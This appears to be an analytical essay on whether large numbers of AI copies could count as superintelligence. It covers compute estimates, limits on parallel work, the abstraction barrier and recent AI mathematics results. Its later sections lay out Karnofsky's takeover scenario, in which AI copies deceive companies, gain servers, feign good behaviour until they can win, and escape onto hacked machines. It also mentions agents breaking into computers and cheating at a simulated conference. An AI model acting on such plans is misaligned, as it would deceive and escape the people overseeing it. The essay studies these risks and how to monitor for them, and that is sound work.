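DeepMind's definition compares a superintelligence with tens of thousands of coordinated experts who have ten years, and allows it a tenth of that time. Suppose there are 20,000 experts and each works 2,000 hours a year. Over ten years they put in

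20,000 × 2,000 × 10 = 400 million hours

A copy that runs all year works 8,760 hours, so about 46,000 copies with the experts' skill and speed could do 400 million hours of work in one year. At ten times human speed, about 4,600 copies would be enough.

A leading developer could probably run a million copies on the chips it used for training. If each worked at a person's pace, they would finish the job in 17 days. But if an hour of expert work takes 100,000 to a million tokens, as software tasks did for GPT-5, and each copy writes 10 tokens a second, they would need between seven weeks and 15 months. If long contexts also cut the number of copies to 25,000, the job would take between 5 and 51 years.

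So the hardware of 2026 may or may not be enough, but any shortage would not last long. If the number of copies grew 7.5-fold a year, in line with the low estimate for growth in effective compute, even the 51-year estimate would fall to less than a year after two years of growth. A large company could also afford the work. At $4 to $40 an hour, 400 million hours of work by the copies would cost $1.6 billion to $16 billion, compared with $48 billion for engineers at $120 an hour.

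The calculation assumes that each copy is as skilled as the experts. Under DeepMind's definition, an AGI only has to match the median person, and 46,000 typical adults could not do the work of 20,000 physicists. The argument is therefore much stronger for full AGI. Copies of a median-level AGI might still beat expert groups in the fields where it is superhuman, but superintelligence requires beating them in virtually all fields.

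### Work that has to happen in order

Some thinking can't start until earlier thinking has finished. Suppose a ten-year project consists entirely of such steps, so only one expert can work on it at a time. At 2,000 working hours a year, the project takes 20,000 hours of thought. A copy that works at human speed without breaks would need 2.3 years to finish it, and extra copies wouldn't shorten that time.

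A copy that thinks at least 2.3 times as fast as a person would finish within the year. At 100 tokens a second and GPT-5's token use, an hour of expert work takes a model between 17 minutes and nearly three hours, so it might not finish in time. At 750 tokens a second, the speed of the fastest service in 2026, it would finish in time even with the highest token use, if running tools took little time. Serial thinking is therefore a smaller obstacle to superintelligence than it first seems, because a modest increase in speed overcomes it.

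Thinking faster does not shorten waits imposed by the physical world, such as a five-year drug trial. Taken literally, DeepMind's time limit would rule out every possible system on a project that included such a trial, so it makes sense to apply the limit only to time spent thinking.

### Diminishing returns to more copies

Doubling the number of workers rarely doubles what they achieve, because some of them duplicate each other's work or have nothing useful to do. One way to model this is to assume that N workers achieve N^λ times as much as one. With λ at 1, twice as many workers achieve twice as much. With λ at 0.5, it takes four times as many. To match the 20,000 experts within a year, a company then needs

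copies = 20,000 × (10/(4.38 × s))^(1/λ)

Here s is how many times faster than a person each copy thinks, and 4.38 is a copy's yearly working hours divided by a person's.

| λ | Copies needed at human speed | Copies needed at ten times human speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46,000 | 4,600 |
| 0.75 | 60,000 | 2,800 |
| 0.5 | 104,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.25 | 543,000 | 54 |

When work is hard to share, speed matters more than numbers. At human speed, diminishing returns raise the number of copies needed to match the 20,000 experts, though it stays below a million. At ten times human speed, diminishing returns lower that number, because they also limit what the experts can achieve together. With λ at 0.25, the experts together achieve only 12 times as much as one expert would, so a few dozen very fast copies can match them.

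Copies of one model probably divide work less well than different people do, because the copies tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. The table doesn't account for this. If λ is 0.75 for the experts but 0.5 for the copies, the company needs about 15 million copies at human speed, or 147,000 at ten times human speed. Genewein and colleagues attribute the intelligence of human groups partly to members specialising in different things, and consider it an open question how far identical models can gain in the same way.

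Individual researchers have become more productive, but collective scientific progress has slowed by most measures. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan expects AI to make this worse because everyone uses the same few models and their ideas become more alike. If he is right, a million AI researchers could publish a great deal but discover much less than we would expect from so many.

### More thinking or better thinking

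Some problems may require a more capable mind, no matter how long less capable ones work on them. Genewein and colleagues point out that brute-force search fails even in chess when programmers only add compute. Most of the progress came from programs that were better at choosing which moves to examine.

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, beat a team of more than 50,000 people who voted on each move over the internet. The crowd played far better than its average member, largely because it followed the analysis of a few strong players. Even with a less crude way to combine ideas than voting, it would still have needed somebody to find the right move.

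In his 2014 book, Nick Bostrom argues more generally that better minds are possible. Some people of normal intelligence are tone-deaf from birth and can't hum a simple tune. More time or effort doesn't fix this, because the ability depends on particular circuits in the brain. Bostrom infers that there may be other valuable talents that no human has, because no human brain has the circuits for them. A system with such a talent could easily do things that human-like minds could not do at any speed. The inference is reasonable, but nobody can say what the missing talents are or how much they would matter.

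In a more familiar version, a superintelligence would be as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, calls this analogy deceptive because the gap between chimps and people is "a zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". People have symbolic language, which chimps lack, and can build on what earlier generations learned.

History partly supports Vinding. For hundreds of thousands of years, people were not much more powerful than other apes. Most of their power came in the last few thousand years, as knowledge and tools accumulated, and the industrial revolution almost certainly did not depend on better brains. If accumulated knowledge matters this much, human-level copies that produced and shared knowledge faster could become much more powerful without being individually smarter. But this doesn't rule out further steps like language,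 which humans might be unable to identify, just as a chimpanzee could not have identified language as something it lacked.

### The abstraction barrier

Models learn mostly from human writing, so they start with concepts that people have already formed. Alexander Lerchner of DeepMind suggests that they may be unable to go much beyond these. In his view, computation only manipulates symbols, and a being that experiences the world must first connect those symbols to reality. Genewein and colleagues call this possible limit the abstraction barrier. If this barrier exists, models can recombine human concepts extremely well but can't form fundamentally new ones, and their superhuman results come only from speed and memory.

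They illustrate it by imagining a modern model trained on as much text as usual, but with only the scientific knowledge people had before Isaac Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to general relativity, let alone quantum mechanics, because it would lack calculus, universal gravitation and electromagnetism.

That is very likely true, but it would be true of people as well. A brilliant scholar locked in a library in 1660 could not have worked out quantum mechanics, because nobody had yet made the measurements it was developed to explain. The model in the thought experiment may likewise fail for lack of data, however well it can form concepts. A fairer test would be to give it what Newton had, including Kepler's laws and Galileo's experiments, and see whether it arrives at universal gravitation. Researchers could run a version of this by training a model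 only on text from before 1900 and giving it the measurements that puzzled physicists at the time. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because much less text survives from then, so the model would be weaker overall.

AlphaZero is some evidence against a general barrier, since it surpassed human chess players without studying any human games. But in chess it could run unlimited quick experiments with clear results. New concepts in biology or physics have to fit the real world, where experiments are slow.

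They suggest that groups of AI systems could still reach superintelligence even if the barrier kept each system at human level. This is plausible for the many tasks that need only existing concepts, but much less convincing for founding a new science, because a million copies that can't form the necessary concept would get no further than one. How much this matters depends on how strictly one reads "virtually all tasks", since very few tasks require a new science, but some of the most important ones do.

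### What the mathematics of 2026 shows

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November is the most impressive evidence so far. Claude produced it with the mathematician Levent Alpoge, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI #196*. The computer-checkable version had 17.4 million lines, and Anthropic has since used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Genewein and colleagues also list a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones.

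These results could come from better thinking or from much more of it. Suppose an average of 200 mathematicians had worked full time on the Riemann hypothesis since 1859. They would have put in about 67 million hours. A million copies working at human pace would do that much work in less than three days, so solving a very old problem doesn't necessarily require a mind better than a mathematician's. But many of the best mathematicians got stuck on the problem, which suggests that they lacked ideas more than time.

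The proofs also don't settle whether the abstraction barrier exists. People had already stated both conjectures using human concepts, and a computer could check the answers without any experiment. A clearer sign that AI had passed the barrier would be a new concept that mathematicians or physicists adopted because it made many other problems easier. The proofs do matter for the calculation at the start, since they make it hard to argue that copies of 2026 models are too unskilled to compete with experts in mathematics, whatever the reason for their success.

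### Karnofsky's argument about numbers

Copies might be dangerous even if they didn't count as superintelligent. In the essay on Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity by outnumbering it. The argument has five steps:

1. AI systems can do anything that a person working remotely can do.
2. Because their work is profitable, companies run hundreds of millions of copies.
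3. The copies earn money and find ways to run more efficiently, which allows even more copies.
4. They obtain servers that people can't easily shut down, by recruiting human allies or deceiving the companies that run them.
5. They build or take control of enough weapons to defeat everyone else.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies want to do this and that they cooperate, setting aside why they would. He says they would number over a thousand times the staff of Google and over a hundred times the American armed forces, including reserves. He argues that people should worry if a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation through the internet, and that they should worry about AI for the same reason.

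Hundreds of millions of copies is hundreds of times more than a single developer could run in 2026. All the world's chips together might run that many copies of a weaker model, but those chips belong to many companies. The second step is therefore more a forecast for the 2030s than a description of the present.

### Do the copies have physical means?

Large numbers alone don't bring power. The poorest billion people in the world outnumber every army but have little influence over governments. AI copies would start with even less influence, since they have no bodies and no legal right to own anything.

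Karnofsky replies that the copies could earn money, pay people to act for them and rent servers through human allies. Anyone can already rent computing power online without showing up in person. The Hugging Face break-in showed that agents can also get into computers nobody has given them access to.

Replacing the physical economy is much harder. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, and people run the power stations and chip factories. If a group of AI systems destroyed human society before it had enough robots to do this work, its computers would soon stop. The group would have to wait until people had built those robots, or force enough people to keep working. Karnofsky expects the AI systems to wait until they see a chance to win, behaving well while companies and armies give them more responsibility. The argument is therefore fairly strong for a future economy full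 of robots and autonomous weapons, and much weaker for the economy of 2026.

Karnofsky thinks that running only a few AI systems would not remove the danger. Carl Shulman describes a world with plenty of computers but few AI systems as "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped system could copy itself onto hacked or rented machines and use the money it earned to rent more. This would be difficult for current models because of their size, but easier for smaller and cheaper ones.

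### Would other AI systems defend people?

One objection to many stories about AI disasters is that many companies and governments will have AI, and systems that remain loyal could fight the hostile ones. Karnofsky considers this objection reasonable, but thinks it fails if AI systems in general have different goals from people and are willing to cooperate with each other. The outcome would then depend on the total strength of AI compared with the total strength of humanity.

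The objection depends on whether AI systems go wrong together. Suppose there are ten equally powerful models, each with a 10% chance of turning hostile. If the chances are independent, a majority turns hostile in about one case in 7,000. If a shared flaw in training means that either all ten turn hostile or none do, the chance of a hostile majority is 10%. Real models lie between these extremes, because different companies train them but use similar data and methods.

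Copies of a single model offer less protection because they share every flaw in its weights. But some copies may object to what others do, as some agents did when others cheated at the simulated mathematics conference. These copies can protect people only if they can raise the alarm and have reason to expect that someone will act on it. Genewein and colleagues add that copies acting as referees would have to resist persuasion by the agents they were watching.

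### Would the copies share an aim?

A secret plan that involves hundreds of millions of copies has many chances to leak. If one copy in a million reported an invitation to revolt, a hundred million copies would produce a hundred reports. Developers can also send fake invitations to thousands of copies and count how many accept, which no government can do as easily with its soldiers. This test works only if the copies can't tell a fake invitation from a real one. A hostile aim could also spread late, without a long period of secret planning. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that revolutions often begin quickly once people see that they can succeed.

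There is a separate dispute about whether the copies would have a hostile aim at all. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports a discussion in November between Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of AI 2027, and the economist Ege Erdil. They disagreed about how well AI systems would treat people once the systems greatly exceeded humanity in numbers and cognitive power, and about how reassuring it is that current systems mostly seem nice. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at over 50%.

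Today's good behaviour comes from AI systems that people can still switch off. Karnofsky's scenario also predicts good behaviour at this stage, so this behaviour is only weak evidence against that scenario. It is stronger evidence against the idea that training usually produces hostile systems, because most hostile systems would not yet be able to hide their aims consistently.

### Intelligence and power

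Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, while people and organisations stay in control. In a passage quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they break intelligence into capability and power, where power is the ability to change one's surroundings. People have gained power mainly through tools, and Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they find no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

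That claim is too strong, because the human obsolescence test could refute it and seems to have already done so in chess. The distinction between capability and power is more useful. Patel (2026) points out in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that if intelligence means the ability to achieve goals in many areas, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. The Legg-Hutter score avoids this problem by measuring how well an agent acts in a given environment. Stalin's army and secret police were part of his environment, and another ruler in the same position would have had them too.

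However, the distinction also helps Karnofsky's argument. If power comes mostly from tools, knowledge and organisation, AI systems could have it without being smarter than people, as long as they had money, machinery and the ability to act together. That would depend on whether people gave them these things.

The physicist Anthony Aguirre thinks they will. In a paper described in *Import AI 435* (Clark, 2025), he argues that AI gives power to its users while it is a tool, but increasingly absorbs power as it becomes more intelligent, general and autonomous. Control can pass to AI systems in this way without an attack. For example, a manager who lets them make all purchasing decisions still signs the contracts, but may no longer know enough to refuse one.

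In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates three predictions that people often make together: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and those systems will radically transform the world shortly afterwards. Even if a million copies met a definition of superintelligence, the last prediction would not follow, because hospitals, courts and factories would still have to decide to use them.

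Narayanan now states his position more conditionally. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, July 2026) defends the framework as correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. In a later note on Anthropic's measurements of its own research, he observes that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, yet these companies still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify as a task, and thinks this human bottleneck is essential for staying in control. Fully automated self-improvement could remove the bottleneck, so he considers such automation a better target for regulation than superintelligence.

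This puts Narayanan closer to those who worry about superintelligence than he was in the 2025 essay. Both sides can accept that people are fairly safe while they make enough of the important decisions, and both see a danger in AI development that runs without people. They disagree about how long companies will tolerate the delay that human decision-making causes.

The cost of keeping people involved depends on how often the copies need them. Suppose a million copies each need one decision an hour from a person, and each decision takes five minutes. The company would need about 365,000 full-time staff to cover this round the clock, and a competitor that did without them would save a great deal of money. If people made only one in a thousand of these decisions, 365 staff would be enough. But something would have to select which decisions went to people, and if the copies did that, the staff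 would see only the ones the copies selected.
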